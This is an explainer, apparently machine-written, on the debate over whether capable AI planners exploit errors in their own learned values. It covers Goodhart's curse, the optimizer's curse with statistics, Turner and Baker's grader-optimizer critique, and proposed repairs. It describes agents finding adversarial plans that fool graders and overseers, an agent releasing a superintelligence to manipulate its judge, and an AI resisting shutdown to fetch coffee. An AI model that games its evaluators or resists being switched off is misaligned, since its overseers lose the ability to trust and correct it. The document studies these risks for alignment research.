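# Do trained AI agents search for plans that fool their own values? The critique of grader-optimization

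## Why might a capable planner exploit errors in its own values?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of its theory concerns agents that plan by comparing possible courses of action against an internal standard of value and carrying out the one that rates best. According to an old argument in the field, such an agent grows more dangerous as it gets better at planning, even when its values are nearly right, because a wider search turns up more of the cases in which they are wrong. Since 2022, the researcher Alex Turner and others have answered that this argument applies to a badly designed agent, not the kind that training tends to produce. Their critics reply that skilled planning brings the danger back. Much of the original argument is statistical, and the statistics support less than people on either side sometimes assume.

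### An AI that makes diamonds

The usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked for the specification of a program that would, given absurdly large computing power, create about as much diamond as physics allows. He picked diamond because, unlike human welfare, it has a chemical definition that people don't need to argue over. Under the page's definition, a carbon atom counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

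Yudkowsky's problem gives the program a correct goal. Suppose the problem is the same except that the AI learned what a diamond is from examples. A *plan* is a sequence of actions the AI could carry out, or a description of one, such as buying a press and squeezing graphite in it. The *world model* is the part of the AI that predicts what would follow from the plan. A *grader* is anything that scores plans, including a person or a separate program. Here, the grader is the part of the AI that embodies its values, and the score is the amount of diamond in the predicted result. *Argmax* is the rule of choosing the highest-scoring option of all those considered.

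Because the grader learned from a limited set of examples, some of its scores are wrong. Silicon carbide is hard and sparkles like diamond, but it is not diamond, because each of its carbon atoms bonds to four silicon atoms. If the training examples included no silicon carbide, the grader might give full marks to a plan that fills a warehouse with it. Such a plan is an *adversarial input*, meaning one that gets a high score because it triggers an error in the grader. The AI's own search can find such an input without any adversary. Errors in the world model have the same effect. If the world model wrongly predicts that some cheap reaction yields diamond, every plan built on that reaction scores too high.

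### The argument from strong optimization

The argument for catastrophe appears in a very pure form in *Goodhart's Curse*, another Arbital page, whose title is a phrase that Yudkowsky coined. Applied to the diamond AI, it has four premises:

1. Training leaves errors in the AI's values, so that on some plans the score lies well above the diamond the plan would really yield.
2. A more capable planner considers more plans.
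3. The more plans the AI considers, the more likely it is that the top-scored plan owes its place to an error.
4. A powerful AI carries out the top-scored plan, on a scale that people cannot reverse.

According to this argument, a capable enough planner with slightly wrong values will do something its makers would regard as a disaster, even if it doesn't want the disaster or know that its values contain a mistake.

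Few people dispute the first premise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that limited data, limited models and imperfect training guarantee some gap between the objective a system learns and the one its developers intended, and that nobody can write down human intentions exactly. The second premise follows mostly from combinatorics. An AI with ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million plans to choose from, and it can search them without listing each one. *Goodhart's Curse* points out that a method climbing step by step towards higher scores also selects from a large space, and that it follows errors that inflate the score as readily as it follows real value.

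Yudkowsky's phrase joins two older ideas. The first is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded long programs whether or not they did more. The second idea, the optimizer's curse, supports the third premise and has been quantified.

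### How far the winner is overrated

Smith and Winkler wrote *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for business analysts who rank investments by estimated value. In a diamond version of their simplest case, the AI compares three plans that would all yield the same number of diamonds. Each plan's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so any single score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest-scoring plan tends to have a positive error, and on average its score exceeds its true value by 0.85. With ten plans, the average excess is 1.54.

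*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short rule for larger cases. If n scores are independent and each has probability F(v) of being at most v, then the probability that all of them are at most v is F(v) raised to the power n. This is also the probability that the top score is at most v, so the rule gives the top score's whole distribution, for any distribution of errors. The table applies the rule to normal errors and to Pareto errors, which are rarely very large but are so much more often than normal errors. The Pareto distribution used here has a probability of exceeding x that falls as 1/x³, and it is shifted and rescaled to have the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1) as the normal distribution.

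| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner, normal errors | Average overrating of the winner, Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 155 |

With three plans, the overrating is smaller under Pareto errors than under normal ones, because most Pareto errors are small and a sample of three seldom contains a big one. Under normal errors, the overrating grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, so a search has to become enormously wider to make it noticeably worse. It grows much faster under these Pareto errors, with the cube root of the number of plans, so a search a thousand times wider makes it about ten times worse. Statisticians call distributions like the Pareto heavy-tailed and those like the normal light-tailed.

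The optimizer's curse is strongest when plans have equal value. When Smith and Winkler set the true values of three alternatives one standard deviation apart, the best alternative scored highest 73 percent of the time and the overrating shrank, though less than they first reported. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler 2007) changed the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. Errors shared across plans also weaken the effect. If the diamond AI misjudges the price of graphite, it misjudges every plan that uses graphite in the same direction, so the mistake has little effect on how those plans rank against each other.

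But as long as each plan's score is right on average, the winning plan is never underrated on average. Its score is at least as high as the truly best plan's score, and its true value is at most as high as that plan's true value. So the winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the error on the truly best plan, which averages zero.

### From disappointment to harm

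This shows that the AI will get less diamond than its scores predicted, but not yet that it chose badly. As the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and the decisions may still be perfectly good.

Suppose the true values of the plans vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and independent normal errors of the same size distort the scores. On average, half of any high score is then real value and half is error. If the AI picks the best-looking of ten plans, the score is about 2.2 and the true value about 1.1. With a million plans, the score is about 6.9 and the true value about 3.4. The disappointment, meaning the gap between score and true value, has more than tripled, but so has the amount of diamond. An agent in this situation should search as widely as it can and then discount the forecast. *Goodhart's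 Curse* accepts a version of this, and acknowledges that nobody has yet written out the exact conditions for the curse in a convincing way. A forum post called *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that are often treated as one. The first is that aiming at a stand-in for a goal achieves less than aiming at the goal would, which is a tautology. The second is that pursuing the stand-in hard eventually makes things worse, which is false for some pairs of stand-in and goal.

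So the third premise needs a further assumption to lead to catastrophe, and one candidate is that the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that accepts only plans scoring above some threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, the expected true value of an accepted plan also grows without limit. If the errors are independent but have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value falls back to that of a plan picked at random. This is because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error, so it gives almost no information about the diamonds a plan would produce.

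El-Mhamdi and Hoang model how true value changes as selection gets stricter, with true values limited to between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponentially distributed, true value rises and then levels off. If they follow a power law, such as the Pareto distribution, true value rises, peaks and then drops sharply. Their rule of thumb for the power-law case is that even when scores and true values have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. But the outcome depends on how heavy the tail of the errors is compared with the tail of the true values. If a few plans really would make thousands of times more diamond than the rest, and the errors have a thinner tail than that, a very high score is still strong evidence that a plan is good.

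There is only a little evidence about which case applies to learned graders. Kwa and colleagues examined open-source reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. They used these models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The samples cover a tiny share of possible texts, so they are weak evidence of what an intensive search might find.

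Independent heavy-tailed errors do limited damage. They leave the AI with an average plan, and an average plan for making diamonds probably makes none and hurts nobody. Results can be far worse than average only if the size of the errors depends on the plan. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates err by about $2 (one standard deviation), and five worth minus $20 each, whose estimates err by about $100. All the errors are normally distributed and average out to zero. One of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90 percent of the time, because only the bad group has errors large enough to produce a very high estimate. With more bad actions of the same sort, that figure soon approaches 100 percent.

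The diamond AI could end up in this position because its grader learned from ordinary plans, with presses and furnaces in them, and is accurate about those. Its scores for plans unlike anything in training have much larger errors, and a more capable planner reaches more of these plans. If they are also worse on average, a wider search moves the choice towards the plans that are scored least accurately and do the most harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value of the selected option can fall without limit. This happens in one of their constructions even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, because the error distribution has a heavier tail for worse options.

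Light-tailed errors give no protection once the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are normally distributed and scores are exact for very good and very bad plans, with normally distributed errors only for mediocre ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans. (They put the limiting true value at 0, but direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range. Either way, the agent passes over much better plans.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies a related model in which better plans carry smaller errors, and there true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. How errors are distributed between good and bad plans therefore matters at least as much as how heavy their tails are.

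Maier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from results of this kind. They argue that general-purpose systems need a fixed limit on how hard developers optimize them, because nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies. This is a reasonable argument for caution but a weaker one for predicting catastrophe, since developers who don't know which of these cases they are in may be in a mild one. Similarly, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows only that catastrophe is possible, using toy models in which it can occur even though researchers can enforce strong guarantees.

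A wrongly scored plan may also be harmless, and no theorem about tails can rule that out. If the grader's worst error is to score a pattern of scratches on glass as a ton of diamond, the AI will scratch glass. That becomes a catastrophe only if more scratches score even higher and the AI has the means to take over every factory to make them. The fourth premise has to supply both conditions.

### Correcting the scores

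Smith and Winkler did not leave their executives with the curse. Their remedy is to treat each score as a piece of noisy evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior, meaning an estimate of how good such plans usually are. When both the prior and the errors are normal, the corrected value is

m + k(s − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where s is the score, m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The noisier the score, the closer k is to zero and the further the corrected value moves back towards m.

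With a prior of mean $0 and standard deviation $20, the correction leads the AI to pick a good action from the two groups in *Goodhart's Curse*. The best-looking of the five bad actions scores about $96 on average, but with σ at $100, k is about 0.04 and the corrected value is under $4. The best-looking good action scores about $12 and keeps nearly all of it. If σ had been the same for all ten actions, k would have been too, and the correction would have moved every score towards $0 by the same proportion without changing the order. This answers a question readers raised under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), which recommended the method. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others or when the AI has different priors for different plans. Otherwise, it only stops the AI from overestimating the value of the plan it picks.

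Other readers asked where the prior comes from, which is the harder problem. Suppose the AI believes that σ for the bad actions is $10 when it is really $100. Then k is 0.8, the $96 becomes $77, and the AI picks the bad action again. *Goodhart's Curse* makes the general point that the corrected score is still a score, so if the prior or the assumed error sizes are badly off for some class of plans, a wide enough search will find that class and choose a plan from it. The correction works about as well as the AI understands how wrong it could be, and that understanding is likely to be worst for strange plans, where the AI needs it most.

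A more ambitious version of the remedy would have the AI treat its values as uncertain estimates of a target, such as what humans really want, and avoid plans on which the estimate is shaky. Yudkowsky replies that somebody has to define the target, and that definition can also be wrong. He imagines an AI whose target somehow refers to human brains. While it knows little about brains, it listens when people shout at it to stop. Later it scans a brain, settles every question the definition left open, and finds that the best outcome under the definition is to feed everyone heroin. By then it learns nothing new from the shouting, and it no longer has the uncertainty that kept it cautious. The example is contrived, but the weakness is real, because doubt about a badly defined target protects people only until the AI resolves it.

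*Goodhart's Curse* mentions milder forms of optimization as a possible solution, but warns that the search could also exploit a loophole in the definition of "mild". Alex Turner and Garrett Baker objected in 2022 that the curse is this strong only in agents designed to maximize a grader's output or to choose the highest-scoring of all possible plans. They argued that an agent that simply acts on its values has no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in them.

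## What goes wrong in an agent that aims at high evaluations?

Turner and Baker criticize a design that appears in several alignment proposals, in which one part of the AI, the *actor*, comes up with plans and a grader scores them. The designers need a grader that judges plans well and an actor that tries to find plans the grader will score highly. Turner and Baker argued that getting such an actor ruins the project. An actor that aims solely for a high score for diamond production will make diamonds only while that is the best way to get the score, and a capable actor will find better ways.

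The critique calls an agent that aims at high evaluations a *grader-optimizer*. Some readers took the term to cover any agent that scores its options, so a clarification added in December 2022 limited it to agents that pursue the grader's output as their main or only goal. Suppose a man thinks of five things to do with his brother today and picks the one that sounds most fun. He uses a grader, but he wants fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as the most fun. A man who wants fun would turn down a plan that merely tricks him into expecting a good time, but a grader-optimizer would gladly accept it. Critics of the argument doubt that this distinction holds in a machine that picks its top-scored plan either way, but it is clear enough to state the argument.

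### The two children

Turner and Baker explain the danger with a parable. A mother wants her son, who has been fooling around at school, to take his education seriously, and she can set his motives directly. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. For each plan he considers, the model predicts the consequences and adds a mark for hard work to a mark for good behavior. He carries out the plan with the highest total.

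At first both boys study, and their mother would see no difference between them. Then evaluation-child learns more about her. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so plans that put him near that teacher score slightly higher in his model of her. He starts to study a bit less and hang around the gym a bit more. Later he is clever enough to work out how she evaluates plans, and he looks for inputs that break the procedure. A good day's work scores 8 or 9, but perhaps the model returns 10 million for any plan in which he scribbles certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, so he does that.

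This is absurd but harmless. Turner and Baker get from there to catastrophe by counting plans. Suppose evaluation-child has become superintelligent and picks at random among the plans with the maximum score. In some of them, he himself persuades the model of his mother. In others, he writes and releases a second superintelligence to do it. If the second method takes fewer actions, it leaves more of the plan free to vary, so more plans use it. With ten possible actions at each step, a method that is three steps shorter appears in about a thousand times as many plans. He therefore most likely releases the superintelligence, and everyone dies. Turner and Baker assume that the second method takes fewer actions but don't show it, so this part of the story is a conjecture.

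Value-child also grows up and still works hard. He wants to stay that way, so he watches for things that might change him, such as a growing taste for candy. Turner and Baker grant that a superintelligence with his values might still do harm. They claim only that value-child has no reason to look for the symbols on the blackboard.

The mother in the parable can make her child care about hard work, and no AI developer has that kind of power. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, asked how one would make a child care about it. Turner replied that some people do, so such minds are possible, and suggested praise and M&Ms at the right moments. This is a fair defense of the parable, which only needs such a mind to be possible, but it is little evidence of how often training would produce one.

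### What the critique leaves alone

Turner and Baker's critique applies only to trained agents that aim for high scores. They don't object to using graders in training. If developers give a robot a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond, the reward changes the robot's network and therefore how it makes decisions. The trained robot may or may not want high rewards.

The grader does not have to exist physically. Turner's example is an AI that chooses plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them if he thought for a while. Einstein is dead, so the AI cannot bribe him, but it can still look for plans that would have misled him. The grader could also be a mathematical function that takes a sequence of actions and returns an expected number of diamonds.

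For the same reason, the critique is not about *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that computes its reward. Daniel Dewey had discussed a remedy for that, which is to build the scoring rule into the agent and have it judge every possible future by the rule it has now. A future in which the agent has rewired the rule to return a million scores no higher under the present rule, so the agent has no reason to rewire it. Evaluation-child already judges every future by his present model of his mother, which he never alters, and he still finds the symbols.

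### Plans that fool a careful grader

Turner and Baker describe three graders for diamond plans and a way to fool each. The most elaborate grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would yield in the next century and then write down a number. There are astronomically many long sequences of actions, and Turner and Baker expect at least one to impair the minds of the people studying it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number.

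A simpler grader predicts the world 100 years from now and counts the diamond crystals in it. An agent may find it easier to have many diamonds on the day of the count than to keep them permanently. A plan could also win because the prediction is wrong or because the formula counts something else as diamond. The last grader uses a humanlike concept of diamond and scores a plan by how strongly its predicted results activate that concept. The results that activate it most need not include diamonds, as with the warehouse of silicon carbide.

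These arguments suggest that a fooling plan probably exists, but they give no estimate of how hard it would be to find. Turner and Baker add that simple goals seem to have the same problem as grand ones. They expect that a superintelligent actor able to search over real-world plans would fool a grader even if the goal were petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, and they infer that the problem comes from the actor-grader arrangement, not the goal. A reader found an exception. A grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 point for sitting in a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed the claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are the ones they would want a superintelligence for.

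Another reader doubted that a grader inside the agent would be easier to fool in an open-ended setting, or that fooling it would have much to do with dangerous actions. Turner answered that it is hard to imagine a position in the video game Dota 2 that would compel a human judge to give it a ridiculous score, but a real-world plan can play on the judge's insecurities and bad memories. This answers the doubt about open-endedness well, but it doesn't answer the one about danger, because symbols on a blackboard can fool the grader without hurting anyone.

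### Why argmax is a trap

An agent that doesn't want a high score can still end up with the same plans if it takes the argmax over all possible plans. Theorists often use such an agent as an idealization of intelligence. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The idea is appealing because, if checking one more plan takes no effort, the agent seems to lose nothing by checking it. It can ignore the plan if it is worse than the others.

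Turner and Baker reply that the offer is good only if the plans are ordinary. "Every possible plan" includes all the plans that fool the grader, so the optimizer's curse applies fully, although the harm depends on which plans the grader misjudges.

Turner and Baker do not claim that anyone escapes the curse completely. Turner says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. He might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he thought about it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to kill him. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, responded that a short list is not safe in itself, because the process that brought the three plans to mind also selected them, and its errors matter too.

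### Parts that work against each other

Turner and Baker also base an objection on Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which proposes that an AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off switch, the operators should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. Engineers build a containment shell around a nuclear reactor as a precaution, but they don't intend the core to melt. Similarly, designers may disconnect an AI from the internet as a fallback, but they should not build one that searches for a way online and then rely on the search failing.

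Turner and Baker apply this to the parts of a single AI. The actor tries to fool the grader, the grader tries to catch the actor, and the designers hope that the grader wins. The AI therefore wastes effort working against itself. Turner sees the same waste in argmax, because an agent that scores every possible plan must also protect its judgment from the plans most likely to fool it.

Shah disputed that a grader-optimizer is in conflict with itself. If the actor never considers whether the grader is right, it wants only a high output from the grader, so fooling the grader counts as success and the actor would gain nothing by giving up its aim. Charles Foster, who was defending the critique, conceded that he had claimed too much here. There is a conflict if the designers count as part of the system, but Shah said that an AI with slightly wrong values of its own is also in conflict with its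 designers.

Arbital acknowledges that such conflicts are hard to avoid. An AI that looks for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is smart enough, also look for ways to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The page calls implementing the principle a major open problem. The principle is therefore a reason to dislike grader-optimization, but it doesn't supply an alternative.

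### Better graders

Turner and Baker doubt that developers can solve this problem by making the actor and the grader smarter in step and keeping the grader ahead. This approach relies on judging a plan being easier than inventing one. That is often true, but they argue that it stops being true once the actor knows how the grader works and wants to fool it. Without experimental evidence, they put about 95 percent on the claim that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent on the same claim for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor.

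Shah thinks this sets the bar too high. On his view, a grader can have errors as long as the agent it faces can't exploit them. He would also show the grader the reasoning behind a plan, or even the agent's whole training history, because a grader that sees only an instruction to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond has little chance of telling whether this is safe. And a good grader would reject plans that make the agent much smarter without improving the grader to match.

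*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a compatible account of when an AI exploits a second system that helps train or oversee it. The risk rises with the AI's incentive to exploit that system and its ability to do so, including the computing power it can use. By that account, Shah's repair could work against an agent of limited ability. But a grader-optimizer has the strongest possible incentive to exploit its grader, so the grader would have to stay ahead of the agent for as long as the agent kept improving.

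Dai answered the case of the 5,000-year graders differently. He would spend the first 4,999 years slowly and carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure that he could judge a plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that the actor would hack any grader short of a perfectly robust function from plans to grades. That claim is too strong, since a plan can't corrupt a grader who never reads it. But a grader who never reads any plans is useless, and if Dai reads only some of them, the actor's task is to get a bad plan past whatever check decides which ones are safe to read.

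Dai also pointed out that grantmakers in the effective altruism movement read proposals written to win them over, and that they respond by tightening their checks, yet nobody considers their work doomed. Turner agreed that grantmakers should tighten their checks, because people who want status and power already exist. But he argued that someone who could design the applicants from scratch would be unwise to make them care above all about the grantmakers' opinion.

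A reader suggested another option, an ensemble of graders trained from different starting points or on different information, with the actor choosing plans that score well with all of them. If each of five graders had an independent 1 percent chance of badly overrating a given plan, the chance that all five would overrate it would be one in ten billion. But graders that learned from similar examples have similar blind spots, and if none of them ever saw silicon carbide, all five may mistake it for diamond. The reader suspected that a superintelligence could still find plans that fool them all. Turner objected that adding graders does not stop the actor from wanting to fool them.

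The designers could also give the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious, such as one that begins with the AI writing a superintelligence. Turner and Baker reply that a complete rule for spotting bad plans would amount to a scoring rule that is adequate for every plan, which the designers lacked. The designers could instead penalize the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, but this requires a tool that reads the actor's thoughts, and an adversarial input might fool it as well.

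Foster and Shah, on opposite sides of the dispute, were more hopeful about reading an agent's thoughts. They agreed that if people could see why an agent favored a plan, they could reject the plan because its motive was bad, even if its consequences were too complicated to predict. This looks like the most promising repair to the grader, but it is limited by the available methods for reading a network.

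### Weaker searches

Other repairs make the actor search less hard. It could *satisfice* by accepting any plan that scores above some threshold. Turner and Baker reply, using the counting argument from the parable, that a plan drawn at random from the high scorers might still be likely to build a malign superintelligence. If scores are capped at 1, some honest plans may reach the maximum, but Turner and Baker expect many bad ones to reach it too.

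The actor could also *quantilize*, which means drawing a plan at random from, say, the top 1 percent of some base distribution. Unlike satisficing, this guarantees that the actor is at most 100 times as likely to pick a catastrophic plan as it would be if it drew from the whole distribution, even if every catastrophic plan lands in the top 1 percent. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 10,000.

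Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution and the threshold would come from, and whether any threshold would give mostly real diamonds if the base weighted all possible plans equally. Their worry is reasonable for that base, because hardly any random sequences of actions make diamonds at all. A base of plans that people might write themselves would be safer, but then the AI would seldom do much better than people. Quantilizing limits the damage but also makes the AI less capable, so designers have to decide how much ability to give up for safety.

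Turner and Baker accept one use for the grader, which is to train the actor to care about diamonds. Shah doubts that this avoids the problem, because a developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards the AI for it may teach the AI to value pictures. Shah therefore thinks that training good values also requires a grader that is hard to fool.

### The proposals at stake

Turner concluded that researchers should give up on every scheme that motivates an AI to get high outputs from a grader. Some of these schemes use *indirect normativity*, which means describing what is good by describing how to find out. In them, an AI maximizes the ratings of an idealized judge. He made an exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic civilization would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. Dai objected that an idealized judge could get the same result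 by giving 1 to exactly that plan and 0 to all others. Turner called this a good point but still tentatively preferred his own version, because the judge might be unable to tell whether a plan really ran the program it was presented as running.

Another target of the critique is Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent*. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would act half-heartedly, and if Arthur were smarter than Hugh expected, some of his intelligence would be wasted. Turner predicts worse mistakes, because a smarter Arthur would also better understand where Hugh's judgment fails.

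Christiano had noticed the danger that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano's solution was to make Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation only if Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur would not begin one. This blocks the search that Turner and Baker fear if Hugh can judge the small steps reliably. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

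A later essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes the hope behind the proposal as an AI that would avoid lying to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to lie, but warns that this sounds much simpler than it is. Such an AI needn't be a grader-optimizer, since it could care about what its supervisors want without treating their approval as a score to maximize.

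Turner accepts that the number of available actions matters. An approval-directed agent rates single actions, and there are exponentially fewer actions than plans. He expects adversarial inputs to cause little trouble when only a few actions are possible, but if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find wording that exploits the overseer.

Developers can also use approval purely for training. In an interview with Filan (2025), Google DeepMind research scientist David Lindner discussed one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA optimizes each action for a human's sense of whether that action is generally good. This is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Turner and Baker's critique would apply to MONA only if the trained AI came to want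 the approval itself.

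## How does acting on values differ from maximizing an evaluation of them?

Turner's alternative to the grader-optimizer is a *value-executor*, an agent whose learned values steer its decisions but which does not aim for a high score from those values. Value-child, the boy in the parable who cares about working hard, is an example. To explain how such an agent could be clever and still have no use for the symbols on the blackboard, Turner drew on the account of values in shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. He has had more trouble turning that account into a definition that distinguishes value-executors from grader-optimizers.

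### Values as many small influences

A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. Turner describes an agent's whole way of deciding as a function from mental contexts to actions, and the shards are parts of the machinery that computes it. On this account, if a girl values doing well at school, that value is just an influence in her brain that, in a range of situations, favors actions and plans that lead to learning, good grades or the respect of her classmates.

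Turner's main example is a person who values candy. The candy shard is a bundle of smaller rules, and he lists three of them, with made-up numbers:

1. If something in the middle of the visual field looks like candy, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50 and the sugar level is below 6, and the plan now taking shape makes candy obtainable, tell the planning machinery to make getting candy a subgoal.
3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

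He supposes that there are a few thousand such rules, and that tens of thousands of reinforcing experiences over a lifetime put them there.

A person who lost the rule about salivating would still value candy. Turner thinks the value would also survive the loss of many other rules and changes in each rule's strength or trigger, such as a hunger threshold of 14 instead of 20 or the word "sweets" instead of "candy". It would not survive if every rule referred to flowers instead, because the person would then probably eat flowers when hungry. Rules that almost never fire matter little. Turner imagines having a shard that takes full control of him when he sees a certain QR code and otherwise does nothing, and he expects his life would turn out about the same.

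He concludes that values don't have to be robust in the way a grader must be when an actor is trying to fool it. Suppose two pupils care about school, but one cares slightly more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is reading about physics. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

A reader objected that graders can tolerate small damage as well as shards can. A grader might store a billion patterns, each with a grade, and score a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it resembles. It would work about as well with a few patterns missing. This is correct, so tolerance of small damage doesn't distinguish shards from graders. Turner must also claim that nothing in a value-executor searches for the rare inputs on which the missing pieces would have mattered.

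Turner acknowledges that this tolerance has limits. Another reader worried that slightly strengthening the candy shard might suddenly make killing everyone for their candy attractive. Turner agreed that some changes in the relative strength of shards would alter behavior abruptly, and he called this a key source of danger. He wants to know which changes do this, but the candy example doesn't answer that question. Charles Foster added that dependence on context also has a drawback, because an influence that training gives an AI in one context may be absent in another where the designers want it.

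### Why "maximizing a value" is a type error

Turner says that "maximize my candy value", read literally, is a type error. In programming, that means applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. Maximizing requires a quantity, but the first candy rule produces a grab and the third produces saliva. Neither rule scores plans, and their outputs don't even need to be ranked from worse to better.

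One could invent a quantity, such as the firing rate of the candy shard's output neurons, and search for the experience that maximizes it. Turner expects this search to find an adversarial input to the shard rather than a future full of candy. He guesses that applying argmax to a person's shards in general would yield a garbage plan that leaves the person twitching on the floor. This would happen even to someone who loves candy in the ordinary way, so it wouldn't show that their values were defective.

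Some alignment researchers hope to find a mathematical formula for human values that would stay accurate however strongly a machine optimized it. Turner is fairly confident that nothing in his brain computes such a formula. Vivek Hebbar suggested modeling an agent as loyal to an idealized utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and treating the agent's everyday judgments as approximations of it. Turner answered that shards, or learned influences, make the idealized function unnecessary. In his view, people's highest aspirations consist of the same sort of influences as their taste for candy, with no separate source of caring behind them.

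He summarizes the account as "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against," where optimization means finding and improving plans. When the candy shard sets a subgoal, the world model might locate the nearest shop and the planner might choose a route. Both steps help the person get candy, and no part of the person searches for ways to activate the candy shard. A grader-optimizer, by contrast, searches for whatever its grader will rate highly.

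Turner grants that the complaint about types is a little pedantic, because people who talk about maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about. One reader thought that this ordinary meaning brought the problem back. A boy can notice one of his shards, study what it does in real and imagined situations, and conclude that its function is to make him work hard. He can then adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, which can be maximized. The reader believed that very reflective people already do some of this and that a superintelligent AI would finish the process for its own values. Nothing in Turner's account of shards rules this out, so the account may describe most human decisions well but not those of a much more capable agent.

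### A value-executor in code

Turner also wrote a short piece of *pseudocode*, a program sketched for human readers, for an agent that values diamonds. He warned that it leaves a lot out, and that a real shard agent would reason and update its plans less rigidly. The agent has a world model and a diamond shard, which takes a predicted outcome and returns a number. Line by line, the program does the following:

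1. It starts with a plan to do nothing.
2. It asks the world model to predict the consequences of that plan.
3. It passes the prediction to the diamond shard and stores the resulting number as the current score.
4. It asks the world model to suggest five modifications of the current plan.
5. It applies one of the modifications to get a new plan.
6. It predicts the consequences.
7. If the diamond shard returns a number above the current score, it adopts the new plan and the new score. It then turns to the next modification.
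8. After the modifications, it carries out the plan. If this finishes the job, it stops, and otherwise it goes back to step 4.

Carrying out a plan may involve more planning. The agent might collect nearby diamonds, but it might also start a different kind of search, such as research into better ways to make them.

As printed, the program never improves its plan. Step 6 predicts the consequences of the old plan, where Turner seems to have meant the new one. The old plan can't score higher than itself, so the agent would reject every modification and carry out its plan to do nothing. A smaller mistake is that the printed commands try the same five suggestions and then act, while Turner's comments in the code describe asking for new suggestions after each improvement until none helps. Step 6 is easy to correct, and the program then improves its plan as Turner intended.

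For example, suppose the current plan is to run one diamond press for a year, and three modifications come up. The numbers in the table are invented. The naive grader counts everything that looks like a diamond in a predicted picture of the warehouse.

| Plan | Diamonds predicted by the world model | Count by the naive grader |
|---|---|---|
| Run one press for a year | 100 | 100 |
| Run the press hotter, which damages it | 60 | 60 |
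| Buy a second press | 190 | 190 |
| Buy a second press and cover the walls with photographs of diamonds | 190 | 1,000,000 |

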